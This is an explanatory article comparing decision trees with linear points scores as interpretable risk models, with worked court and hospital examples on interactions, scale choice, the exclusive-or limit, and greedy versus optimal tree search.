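# Decision trees as interpretable risk models: interactions, linear scores and accountability

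## What are a risk score and a decision tree, and what is an interaction between risk factors?

A risk model is a rule that uses facts about a person or case to estimate the probability of a later outcome, or to assign a category such as "high risk". Doctors use risk models to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, lenders use them for loan defaults, and courts use them for missed hearings. The facts a model uses, such as age or a prior arrest, are its risk factors. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces risk models back to a 1928 model of parole violation.

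The familiar form in all these fields is the linear score, which gives each factor a fixed weight and adds up the weights. CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke, gives a patient one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the factors and the points. An 80-year-old with hypertension and diabetes has three points, which a conversion table translates into a risk of 5.9%. The risks in the table range from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use in decisions about release before trial, works in much the same way with nine factors. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that the PSA has separate point totals for a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence.

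A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of questions, each depending on the answers before it, rather than by adding up a score. Each question is called a split, each end group with its own prediction is a leaf, and the series of answers that leads to a leaf is a path. For example, the ADHERE tree for patients with acute heart failure uses a threshold for blood urea nitrogen (a sign of how well the kidneys work), then one for blood pressure, then one for creatinine, another kidney measure. According to the review *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure*, the risk of death in hospital ranges from 2.1% to 21.9% across the tree's groups.

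### One person, two models

Suppose a court has records on 400 people whom it released before trial, and its staff want to estimate the chance of a new arrest within a year. The staff know who was under 25 (factor A) and who had an earlier arrest (factor B). These factors divide the 400 people into four groups of 100. Within a year, 5 people with neither factor had a new arrest, compared with 10 with only A, 10 with only B, and 40 with both.

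A points score for this outcome might give one point for being under 25 and one for an earlier arrest, and convert zero, one and two points into risks of 5%, 10% and 19%. A tree might split first on the earlier arrest and then split each branch on age, which makes four leaves.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests per 100 people | 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
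| Risk from the score | 5% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Risk from the tree | 5% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Now take a 22-year-old woman with one earlier arrest. On the score she collects a point for her age and a point for the arrest, and two points mean 19%. In the tree she goes down the "earlier arrest" branch, then down the "under 25" branch, and ends in a leaf with a risk of 40%. The tree reproduces the records because a leaf's prediction is simply the share of past cases in that leaf that had the outcome. (In this small tree the same question follows on both branches. In a larger one the branches can continue with different questions, or one can stop while the other goes on.)

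### Where the 19% comes from

The score's figure for two points follows from logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind scores of this kind. Logistic regression adds weights, but it adds them on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If A and B equal 1 when the factor is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is

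log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B

or, solved for the probability p,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B))).

For people with neither factor the log-odds are −2.944, so b₀ is −2.944. For people with one factor they are −2.197, so each factor has a weight of 0.747. With both factors the sum is −2.944 + 0.747 + 0.747 = −1.450, which is a risk of 19%. To get whole numbers, a designer can count 0.747 as one point, which gives the score in the table.

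Statisticians add log-odds instead of probabilities because a sum of probabilities can exceed 100%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any total converts into a valid probability. As a result, the number of percentage points that each point adds can vary; in the example, the first point adds 5 and the second adds 9.

### Ranking and calibration

One of the two main things people check when testing a risk model is whether it ranks people who have the outcome above people who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimated risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave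 it unchanged. In the court example, the score and the tree put the four groups in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.74 on these records (with ties counting half), even though their risk estimates for the 22-year-old differ by 21 percentage points.

The other is calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes. Among people with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should go on to have the outcome. The score is poorly calibrated here because it estimates a 19% risk for a group in which 40% had a new arrest. The tree's estimates exactly match the records used to build it, but they may not match new cases as well.

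A calibration error can matter a great deal in practice without showing up in the AUC. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which researchers compared on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so if treatment started at an estimated risk of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

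### Interaction, and why it needs a scale

The score and the tree give different results for the 22-year-old because her two factors have a larger combined effect than their separate effects would suggest. An interaction occurs when one factor's effect, measured on a stated scale such as probability or log-odds, depends on the value of another. A factor's main effect is the part of its influence that stays the same whatever the values of the other factors. An additive model, of which a linear score is the simplest case, sums separate functions of single factors, so it contains only main effects on the scale used for the sum.

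On the probability scale, A alone adds 5 percentage points to the baseline risk of 5%, and so does B alone. People with both factors have a risk of 40%, whereas adding the two effects to the baseline would give 15%. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, call this gap the "interaction contrast". It is the risk with both factors, minus the risk with each alone, plus the risk with neither, which here is 40 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 25 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, adding the effects predicts a risk of 19%, as above, so there is an interaction on that scale too.

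A logistic model can accommodate it with a product term, an extra weight b_AB that counts only when A and B are both present:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B + b_AB·A·B.

In the example, b_AB is 1.045, which raises the prediction for people with both factors from 19% to 40%. The person building the score has to choose to include this interaction term, and points scales in public use sometimes contain one. According to NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, the PSA's scale for new violent arrests adds two points for a current violent offence, or three if the person is under 21. Being under 21 adds no points without a current violent offence.

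Leaving out the product term can do less obvious damage than the gap between 19% and 40% suggests. That gap arises if the designer takes the weights from people with one factor and adds them for people with both. Software that fits a logistic regression to all 400 records at once would instead double the weight of each factor, to about 1.5, because the predicted number of new arrests then matches the actual number, both in total and among the people with each factor. The predicted risks are roughly 3% for neither factor, 12% for one and 38% for both. The model still lacks the interaction, but the resulting error is only about two percentage points in every group, so the score looks fairly accurate.

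If the risk with both factors were 19% and the other three groups stayed the same, there would still be an interaction on the probability scale, because 19% is more than the 15% expected from adding the two effects. On the log-odds scale there would be no interaction, and the simple two-point score would be exactly right. Epidemiologists also use a third scale, relative risk, on which effects multiply. A and B each double the risk, so without an interaction both together would quadruple it to 20%.

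| Scale | Risk with both factors if they do not interact | True risk 40% | True risk 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | Interaction | Interaction |
| Relative risk | 20% | Interaction | Slight interaction in the opposite direction |
| Log-odds | 19% | Interaction | No interaction |

Real data on lung cancer show the same pattern. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a risk of 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The risk with both is far higher than the 1.5% predicted by adding the two effects, but lower than the 5.8% predicted by multiplying them. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on at least one of these two scales, so saying that "there is an interaction" without naming the scale conveys almost nothing.

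The choice of scale should therefore depend on the decision being made. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction in relative terms. But 100 doses produce three extra cures in the first group and six in the second, so a clinic with only 100 doses would cure more people by treating the second group. Researchers mostly report interaction on the scale that their software prints. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that their tutorial cites, 61% assessed interaction, but only one study reported a measure on the probability scale.

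### Crossovers

An interaction does not depend on the scale if it is a crossover, in which a factor raises risk in one group and lowers it in another. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) give an example involving one type of hormone replacement therapy, from a large British study of women. Among women with a body mass index below 25, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who never had. Among women with an index of 30 or more, those who had used it had 0.67 times the risk.

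No increasing change of scale removes this pattern. Such a change can stretch or squeeze the differences between risks, but it preserves their order, so the therapy still goes with higher risk in the slimmer women and lower risk in the heavier ones. For the effects to be additive, the therapy would need to have the same effect in both groups, but its effects have opposite signs. For the same reason, no linear score with one fixed weight for the therapy can represent the pattern.

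Crossovers are the clearest reason to use a model that can treat groups differently, but Berrington de González and Cox describe them as relatively rare. They also warn against counting only crossovers as real interactions, because that would overlook important ones like the example with risks of 5, 10, 10 and 40%. An interaction of either kind describes how risks combine in the data. It does not show that one factor acts on the other, or that either causes the outcome.

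### Two claims for trees

People who recommend trees over linear scores make two claims: that trees capture interactions which linear scores miss, and that their form helps people trace a decision and contest it. The ICO's *Annexe 2*, a guide to types of algorithm from Britain's data protection regulator, supports the first claim and the tracing half of the second. It says that trees handle interactions between variables while remaining interpretable, provided the tree is small enough for a reader to follow from end to end. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also recommends trees for data in which more than two factors combine in complex ways. It associates points scores with medicine and criminal justice, where people value a model they can memorise. Neither claim is true by definition. A designer can write a known interaction into a score by hand, as the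 PSA's designers did, so a tree's advantage must come from combinations that nobody thought to include. To contest a decision, the 22-year-old who can read her path through the tree, "earlier arrest, under 25, 40%", still needs some way to get the arrest record corrected if it is wrong.

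## Why can a tree express combinations that a linear score cannot, and what does it express badly?

The four-leaf tree for the court records is also an equation. With A and B equal to 1 or 0 as before, (1 − A) equals 1 only for people without factor A, and the tree's estimate of the risk p is

p = 0.05·(1 − A)(1 − B) + 0.10·A(1 − B) + 0.10·(1 − A)B + 0.40·AB.

For any person, one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0. The 22-year-old with an earlier arrest has A = 1 and B = 1, so the last product equals 1 and her risk is 40%.

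### Each leaf is a product of conditions

Every tree has this form. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, define a decision tree function as

f(x) = a₁·1{x ∈ R₁} + a₂·1{x ∈ R₂} + … + a_L·1{x ∈ R_L},

where x stands for a person's facts, L is the number of leaves, R₁ is the group of people in the first leaf and a₁ is the prediction for that group. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. A person belongs to a leaf only if they meet every condition on its path, so each 1{…} is a product of yes/no conditions. Numerical factors fit in too, because a condition such as "blood urea nitrogen above the threshold" is either true or false.

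In *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, Marshall (2001) describes each leaf of a tree as a conjunction, which is a list of conditions joined by "and". Marshall describes the tree's full rule for who is at high risk as the high-risk leaves joined by "or".

Multiplying out the court equation gives

p = 0.05 + 0.05·A + 0.05·B + 0.25·AB.

The 0.25 is the interaction contrast of 25 percentage points from the previous section. The tree represents it without a product term because people with both factors have their own leaf, and therefore their own prediction.

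The depth of a tree is the number of splits on its longest path. In a tree of depth k, each leaf is a product of at most k conditions, and multiplying it out gives products of at most k factors, so each interaction in the tree involves at most k factors. A tree with a single split contains only a main effect, and a tree of depth two can contain interactions between pairs. This limit holds on every scale, because converting the leaves' risks into log-odds changes the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on but not the products. A tree of depth three can split on seven different factors, but none of its interactions involves more than three of them.

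### One factor but not both

The simplest pattern that a linear score cannot express is the "exclusive or", in which people with exactly one of two factors are at high risk. For example, a hospital might want to flag patients who are likely to be readmitted, based on whether they have a clotting disorder and whether they take a blood-thinning drug. Patients with the disorder who don't take the drug may get clots, and patients who take the drug without having the disorder may bleed. Patients with both or neither are at low risk.

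Suppose a score gives the factors weights w_A and w_B and flags everyone whose total is at least some threshold t. To flag the right patients, it must satisfy four inequalities:

| Patient has | Should the score flag them? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 < t |
| A only | Yes | w_A ≥ t |
| B only | Yes | w_B ≥ t |
| Both | No | w_A + w_B < t |

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w_A + w_B ≥ 2t. The first requires t to be positive, so 2t is greater than t. Then w_A + w_B must also be greater than t, which contradicts the fourth. So no weights, positive or negative, satisfy all four inequalities.

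Adding more factors to a linear score doesn't remove this limit. If four patients differ only in A and B, their other factors add the same amount to each total. This has the same effect as moving the threshold, so the proof still holds. Converting the total into a probability by logistic regression doesn't help either, because the conversion keeps the totals in the same order.

A tree of depth two flags the right patients:

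```
Clotting disorder?
├── no:  Blood thinner?
│        ├── no:  low risk
│        └── yes: high risk
└── yes: Blood thinner?
         ├── no:  high risk
         └── yes: low risk
```

The exclusive or is a crossover, a relatively rare kind of interaction. A linear score handles many other kinds better. In the court example, a score with one point for each factor and a threshold of two identifies exactly the group with a 40% risk, although it underestimates their risk as 19%.

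But a linear score can also fail when no factor ever lowers the risk. Marshall gives a made-up rule for predicting low birth weight, in which a mother is at high risk if she is under 18 (A) and Black (B), or if she smokes (C) and drinks alcohol (D). A score with threshold t would need w_A + w_B ≥ t and w_C + w_D ≥ t to flag the two high-risk pairs. It would also need w_A + w_C < t and w_B + w_D < t, because neither of those pairs meets the rule. The first two inequalities put the sum of all four weights at 2t or more, and the last two put it below 2t, so no linear score can represent the rule.

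### Adding product terms

A linear score can express both rules if the modeller adds product terms. In the hospital example, weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for AB give a total of 1 to patients with exactly one factor and 0 to everyone else. For the birth-weight rule, AB + CD is at least 1 for exactly the mothers who satisfy the rule.

A regression with enough product terms can express anything that a tree on the same yes/no factors can. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) codes each factor as 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, and cites a classical result that any function of yes/no factors is a weighted sum of products of factors coded this way. The exclusive or, for example, becomes a single product of two factors. In practice, the two models differ in who chooses the terms.

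Ten factors form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples, and 1,013 products of two or more factors in all. A modeller can include or leave out each product, so the pairs alone allow 2⁴⁵ different models, about 35 trillion. For a numerical factor such as age, the modeller also has to decide whether to use age itself, its square or a cut-off such as 25 in the product.

The modeller can rely on experts to name the combinations that matter, but then the model contains only interactions that somebody already suspected. Or they can let the data decide, with a statistical test for each candidate. At the usual 5% level, testing 45 pairs would turn up about two interactions by chance even if none were real. Statisticians often shorten the list with a "heredity" rule. The weak version admits an interaction only if at least one of its factors also has an effect by itself. That is sensible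 in most data, but it can rule out the exclusive or. If the four groups of patients are the same size, half of those with the clotting disorder are at high risk and so are half of those without it, so the disorder appears to have no effect. The same is true of the drug. (Methods that grow a tree one split at a time have trouble with the exclusive or for the same reason.)

With a tree, the designer supplies the ten factors and a limit on size, and the algorithm chooses the combinations. It also has a huge number of candidates. Xu and colleagues show that there are at most (dn)^L ways to divide n records into L leaves using d factors, which is 10¹⁶ for 1,000 records, ten factors and four leaves. Yet they find that such a large search increases the error fairly modestly for an optimal tree, meaning one found by searching all trees of a limited size. If the designer knew the right leaves in advance,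 the part of the error due to noise would be roughly proportional to L/n. When the algorithm has to find them, it is roughly proportional to L·log(dn)/n, where log(dn) is about 9 in this example.

Letting an algorithm choose is most useful when different factors matter for different people. For example, a kidney measure might predict death only in patients with low blood pressure, and age only in the rest. A tree can split on the kidney measure in one branch and on age in the other. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functions with this kind of structure, the error of optimal trees falls as fast with more data as any method's can.

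### Ten weights or 1,024 leaves

Trees are bad at expressing risk that adds up across factors without interactions, which is the pattern linear scores handle best. Suppose the true risk is a sum of ten yes/no factors, each with a nonzero weight. A linear score can represent it with 11 numbers (ten weights and an intercept), but a tree needs 1,024 leaves to reproduce it exactly.

Suppose the path to some leaf skipped one of the ten factors. Two people who differed only in that factor could then reach the same leaf and get the same prediction. But their true risks differ by the weight of that factor, so at least one of the predictions would be wrong. Every path must therefore include all ten factors, so each leaf holds just one combination of answers, and the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. This is true even if every factor has the same weight and there are only 11 possible totals, because branches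 that have separated cannot rejoin.

| Yes/no factors | Numbers in the score | Leaves in an exact tree | Average records per leaf, from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 313 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

A tree can be useful without reproducing a sum exactly, but even a close approximation can need many leaves. If the ten factors are independent, have equal weights and are each present in half of all people, each level of splits explains another tenth of the variation in risk. The best tree with eight leaves then explains 30% of the variation, and a tree needs 512 leaves to explain 90%. A small tree does much better if two or three factors have most of the weight.

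The same multiplication occurs when the parts of a sum are more complicated than single factors. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that goes up by one if a first condition holds, and by one more if a second and a third both hold. Two separate trees can represent these parts with one split and two splits. A single tree needs at least five, because a copy of the second tree has to grow from each leaf of the first. In general, a single tree for a sum of unrelated trees needs about as many leaves as their leaf counts multiplied together, so ten single-factor trees with two leaves each again give 1,024. Searching harder for the best tree doesn't remove the problem, because it comes from using only one tree. The paper's method adds up several small trees instead.

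Some threshold rules are just as awkward for a tree. "High risk if at least six of these eleven factors are present" is easy to write as a points score, with one point per factor and a threshold of six. In a tree, every high-risk leaf must have at least six "yes" answers on its path, and each of the 462 ways to choose six factors out of eleven needs its own leaf. Pagallo tested tree-growing methods on this rule in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* and found that they performed poorly.

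Trees also express some interactions clumsily. Parity extends the exclusive or to any number of factors, so that the outcome depends on whether the number of factors present is odd or even. With the 1 and −1 coding, parity is a single product term. But *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) points out that a tree for the parity of n factors must be a full tree of depth n. For ten factors that means 1,024 leaves, compared with one term in a regression, though few people would expect to find parity among ten risk factors in real data.

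### Repeated subtrees

The birth-weight rule, "(A and B) or (C and D)", is one that a tree can express and a linear score cannot. Even so, the tree is longer than the rule:

```
A?
├── yes: B?
│        ├── yes: high risk
│        └── no:  C?
│                 ├── no:  low risk
│                 └── yes: D?
│                          ├── no:  low risk
│                          └── yes: high risk
└── no:  C?
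         ├── no:  low risk
         └── yes: D?
                  ├── no:  low risk
                  └── yes: high risk
```

There are two ways to fail "A and B", either by lacking A or by having A without B. In both cases the tree still has to check "C and D", so the questions about C and D appear twice. Marshall notes that no simpler tree will do and that this one has seven leaves. Longer rules require far more copying. For "(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and K)", a tree that takes the three groups in order has 40 leaves and 39 splits. (Marshall's figure of about 80 leaves seems to count both.)

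Pagallo calls this the replication problem and explains that it makes learning from data harder as well as making the tree larger. The mothers who smoke and drink end up in different parts of the tree, so the algorithm has to detect the importance of that combination separately in each part, using only some of the records. If a part contains too few records, the algorithm may choose the wrong split or stop too early.

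One solution is to let a single question test a combination of conditions. If the first split is "A and B?", the questions about C and D need to appear only once, and if "C and D?" is also available, two splits are enough. Pagallo's algorithm, FRINGE, looks for such questions automatically. It grows a tree, turns pairs of conditions near the high-risk leaves into new yes/no factors, and grows another tree with these added. It repeats this until it finds no new factors. On one artificial rule made of ten conjunctions, the final tree had ten splits, one for each conjunction. The drawback is that each question is harder to read.

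### How fast the error can fall

Having to learn the same thing separately in many places also limits how quickly a tree can improve with more data. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, measured this cost mathematically. They assume that the average outcome is a sum of smooth functions of single numerical factors, s of which are relevant, and that the data consist of n records with random noise. The error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome. They prove that, for trees that predict the average of the records in each leaf, the error cannot fall faster than

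n^(−2/(s+2)).

The bound holds even for someone who uses the true function to choose the best leaves. With a fixed number of factors, the error of the best methods designed for additive data falls as n^(−2/3), however many factors are relevant.

| Relevant factors | Fastest fall in a tree's error | Data needed to halve a tree's error | Data needed to halve an additive model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
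| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 2.8 times |

Both rates come from a rough calculation. Part of a tree's error arises because people in the same leaf get the same prediction despite having different true risks, and this part shrinks as the leaves get smaller. The rest comes from noise in the leaf averages and is proportional to the number of leaves divided by n. If a tree cuts the range of each of the s relevant factors into m intervals, it has m^s leaves. The first part of the error is then proportional to 1/m² and the second to m^s/n. The total is near its lowest when the two parts are about equal, which happens when m is about n^(1/(s+2)). The error is then proportional to 1/m², or n^(−2/(s+2)).

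An additive model can also cut each factor into m intervals, but it estimates the effect of one factor at a time from all the records. The noise for each factor is therefore proportional to m/n instead of m^s/n. The best m is then n^(1/3), which makes the error proportional to n^(−2/3).

For example, with 4,096 records and ten relevant factors, and ignoring constants, the tree has enough data to cut each factor only in two, which gives 1,024 leaves with four records each. The additive model can cut each factor into 16 intervals, with 256 records in each.

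A tree expresses additive effects badly because each leaf's prediction uses only the records in that leaf, however well the splits are chosen. If an earlier arrest raises everyone's risk by the same amount, a linear score uses every record to estimate that amount, while a tree estimates it separately in each part of the tree, using only the records there.

The proof requires the function for each relevant factor to be smooth and to have a clear slope over at least part of its range. It also assumes that the designer chooses the splits with one sample and calculates the leaf averages with another, whereas most software uses the same records for both. Tan and colleagues checked whether this mattered by simulating data with 50 factors, 10 or 20 of them relevant. They used CART, the standard method for growing a tree one split at a time. CART's error fell almost as fast as the bound allows when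 the samples were separate, and was higher but fell at a similar rate when a single sample was used.

Two other assumptions make the theorem harder to apply to risk models. It assumes that the noise is equally large for everyone, but with a yes/no outcome such as a new arrest, the noise depends on the person's risk. It also assumes that outcomes are additive on the scale of the prediction, whereas logistic regression is additive in log-odds. So the table doesn't show how much data a court would need, although a tree still has to estimate the risk in each leaf from that leaf's cases alone.

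Yes/no factors need a separate error bound because a tree with enough leaves can represent their sum exactly. The remaining error comes from noise and depends on how many numbers the model has to estimate. With ten factors, the tree estimates 1,024 leaf averages and the linear model 11 numbers, so the tree needs roughly 93 times as many records to be equally accurate.

Combining many trees helps to some extent. In simulations by Tan and colleagues, the error of random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the data, fell markedly faster than that of single trees, but still more slowly than the best rate for additive data. Vu and Watson (2026) prove in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* that a close relative of the standard random forest achieves the best possible rate for some functions in which different factors matter in different groups.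 Their proof assumes that the number of leaves stays in proportion to the function's complexity, and they note that sums of a few single-factor effects can violate this condition.

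## When does a tree-growing method find a real interaction, and when does it miss or invent one?

A tree can represent an interaction that nobody suspected, but a method still has to find it in a limited number of noisy records. Survey researchers built the first program to do this. Morgan and Sonquist (1963), in *Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal*, wrote that analysts could deal with most problems of survey data, but not with interaction effects. Their program, the Automatic Interaction Detector (AID), divides respondents into two groups by whichever factor most reduces the unexplained variation in the outcome, then divides each group in the same way. *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs* mentions a forerunner that William Belson proposed in England in 1959, and explains that AID needed a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size.

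Critics soon objected that such a program would find patterns whether or not any existed. Marshall recounts that Einhorn, in 1972, called AID one of several "alchemical" methods and warned that it might "make sense out of noise". As with product terms, some of the many candidate splits will look important by chance. Factors with many values are especially risky, because ten categories can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and each is another chance of a false result.

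Later methods dealt with this in two ways. CHAID, which Kass published in 1980, picks the most statistically significant factor instead of the one that explains the most variation, and can split a group into more than two parts. It also makes its tests stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Researchers later applied it repeatedly to psychiatric patients to predict violence. CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, grows an overly large tree and then cuts it back. Loh's *A Brief History of Classification and Regression Trees* (2015) puts AID and CHAID in the first generation of tree methods and CART in the second. All three are greedy, meaning they choose the best single split at each step without looking ahead.

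### One split by hand

CART compares splits by impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group are. If a share p of the group had the outcome, one common measure is the variance, p(1 − p). It is zero if everyone or no one had the outcome and highest at 50%. (The Gini index in most software is twice this number, so it ranks splits identically.)

In the court example, 65 of the 400 people had a new arrest, so p is 0.1625 and the impurity is 0.1361. Splitting on an earlier arrest gives one group of 200 with a risk of 7.5% and an impurity of 0.0694, and another with a risk of 25% and an impurity of 0.1875. The average of the two is 0.1284, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.0077. There is also a shortcut. If the two groups contain shares w₁ and w₂ of the people and have risks p₁ and p₂, the decrease is

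w₁ · w₂ · (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose the court also recorded who lives outside the county, and that this makes little difference.

| Possible first split | Risk if no | Risk if yes | Decrease in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrest | 7.5% | 25% | 0.0077 |
| Under 25 | 7.5% | 25% | 0.0077 |
| Lives outside the county | 14.5% | 18% | 0.0003 |

The first two are tied, so suppose the software picks the earlier arrest. It then repeats the comparison in each branch. Among people with an earlier arrest, age separates a 10% risk from a 40% risk, which lowers the impurity of the whole tree by another 0.0113. Among the rest, age separates 5% from 10%, and the decrease is only 0.0003.

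CART prunes these splits by adding a penalty λ for each leaf to the tree's average impurity and choosing the pruned tree with the lowest total. With λ = 0.001, the split among people with an earlier arrest stays because it reduces average impurity by much more than 0.001. The split among the others reduces it by less, so it is removed. The pruned tree has three leaves, with risks of 7.5%, 10% and 40%. CART chooses λ by cross-validation, repeatedly growing trees on part of the records and measuring their error on the rest.

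Growing a tree first and pruning it afterwards has an advantage over stopping at the first weak split, because a split that achieves little by itself may make a very useful one possible further down. With pruning, the two splits can be evaluated together. But this helps only if the greedy method makes the weak split to begin with.

### When neither factor has an effect by itself

A greedy method can fail when the interaction is an exclusive or. In the hospital example with four groups of equal size, this happens if the risk of readmission is 30% for patients with either the clotting disorder or the blood-thinning drug but not both, and 10% for the others. The average risk is then 20% for patients with the disorder and for those without it, and the same is true of the drug, so splitting on either factor alone doesn't lower the impurity.

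After a split on the disorder, CART would find that the drug separates a 10% risk from a 30% risk in each branch. But the split on the disorder doesn't separate the risks by itself, so CART has no basis for making it first. In a real sample, every irrelevant factor differs a little by chance between patients with and without the outcome, so CART chooses almost at random. With ten factors, it may well choose the disorder or the drug within a few splits, but with hundreds it probably won't.

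In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about which interactions greedy trees can find. They consider d yes/no factors, only s of which affect the outcome. Each factor is present in half of all people, and the factors are independent of one another.

The theorem depends on a condition called the merged-staircase property. To check it, write the true risk as a sum of products, with each factor coded as 1 or −1. The property holds if the products can go in an order in which each one introduces at most one new factor. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, because x₁, x₂ and x₃ come in one at a time. The exclusive or is the single product x₁x₂, which introduces two new factors at once, so it doesn't. The court example passes. With a and b for age and earlier arrest, its risk is

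p = 0.1625 + 0.0875·a + 0.0875·b + 0.0625·ab,

and by the time the interaction appears, both of its factors are already there.

If the property fails, CART's error stays large unless the number of records grows exponentially with d. The same is true of random forests and any other greedy method that judges one factor at a time. If the property holds, CART needs a number of records proportional to 2^s·log d, so going from 100 candidate factors to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. This second result excludes rare cases in which effects cancel exactly, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, where the branch with x₁ = −1 contains a pure exclusive or.

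Tan and colleagues show that, for the exclusive or, a greedy tree trained on up to 2^((d−1)/4 − 2) records has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that predicts the average risk for everyone.

| Candidate factors | Records with which a greedy tree still fails |
|---|---|
| 21 | 8 |
| 41 | 256 |
| 61 | 8,192 |
| 81 | 262,144 |
| 101 | 8,388,608 |

For ten factors the bound is about one record, so it rules out nothing. The theorem is therefore a warning for people who search hundreds of columns in a hospital database, but it matters much less for a court with a short list of factors.

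An exact exclusive or is also unlikely in practice, so Tan and colleagues examine what happens when one factor has a small effect α of its own, as in x₁x₂ + α·x₁. The number of records a greedy tree needs then grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to the exponential limit, so halving α quadruples this minimum. They also simulated noiseless data with 10 to 50 factors and 128 to 32,768 records. The number of records CART needed grew exponentially with the number of factors when α = 0, but not when α was 0.02, one-fiftieth the size of the interaction.

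Some more realistic interactions are also hard for CART. If people are at high risk only when they have all s risk factors, each factor has a small effect by itself, and the merged-staircase property holds. But these effects shrink as s grows, so CART needs about 4^s records, ignoring smaller terms, compared with 2^s for an optimal tree.

The assumption that each factor is present in half of all people makes greedy trees look worse than they often are, and Tan and colleagues say it is unlikely to hold in any real dataset. In the hospital example, suppose 30% of patients take the drug, whether or not they have the disorder. The underlying rule hasn't changed, but the risk is now 24% with the disorder (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%) and 16% without it. This eight-percentage-point gap is easy to detect in a few thousand records.

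A greedy method can also test pairs of factors directly, as Loh's GUIDE (2002) does. GUIDE can find the exclusive or, but not a pattern that appears only when three factors are combined. Testing larger combinations soon takes a lot of computation, because the work per split grows as d^k for combinations of k out of d factors.

### Searching for the best whole tree

Optimal trees avoid the problem because the search compares complete trees, so a first split can be useless until the later ones are in place. One such method is GOSDT, by Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. It minimises

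loss + λ × number of leaves,

where the loss can be the share of people whom the tree puts in the wrong category. Suppose that the exclusive or determines exactly which patients the hospital readmits, and that λ is 0.02. A single leaf gets half of the patients wrong and costs 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52. After one split the tree still gets half of them wrong and costs 0.54, so a greedy method would see no gain. The four-leaf tree makes no errors and costs 0.08.

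The search uses a technique called branch and bound to find this tree without examining every possible tree. Once it has found the tree with a penalized error of 0.08, it can ignore all trees with five or more leaves, because their leaf penalties alone total at least 0.10. It can also abandon any half-built tree in which a finished leaf already misclassifies 10% of all patients, along with every tree that would grow from it. When no candidates remain, the search has proved that no tree has a lower penalized error on these records.

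Dynamic programming saves more work by reusing answers. Patients who have the disorder and don't take the drug are the same group whichever question comes first, so the search only has to work out once how best to divide them. GOSDT identifies each group by the people in it, so it can reuse an answer even when two different sets of questions pick out the same people.

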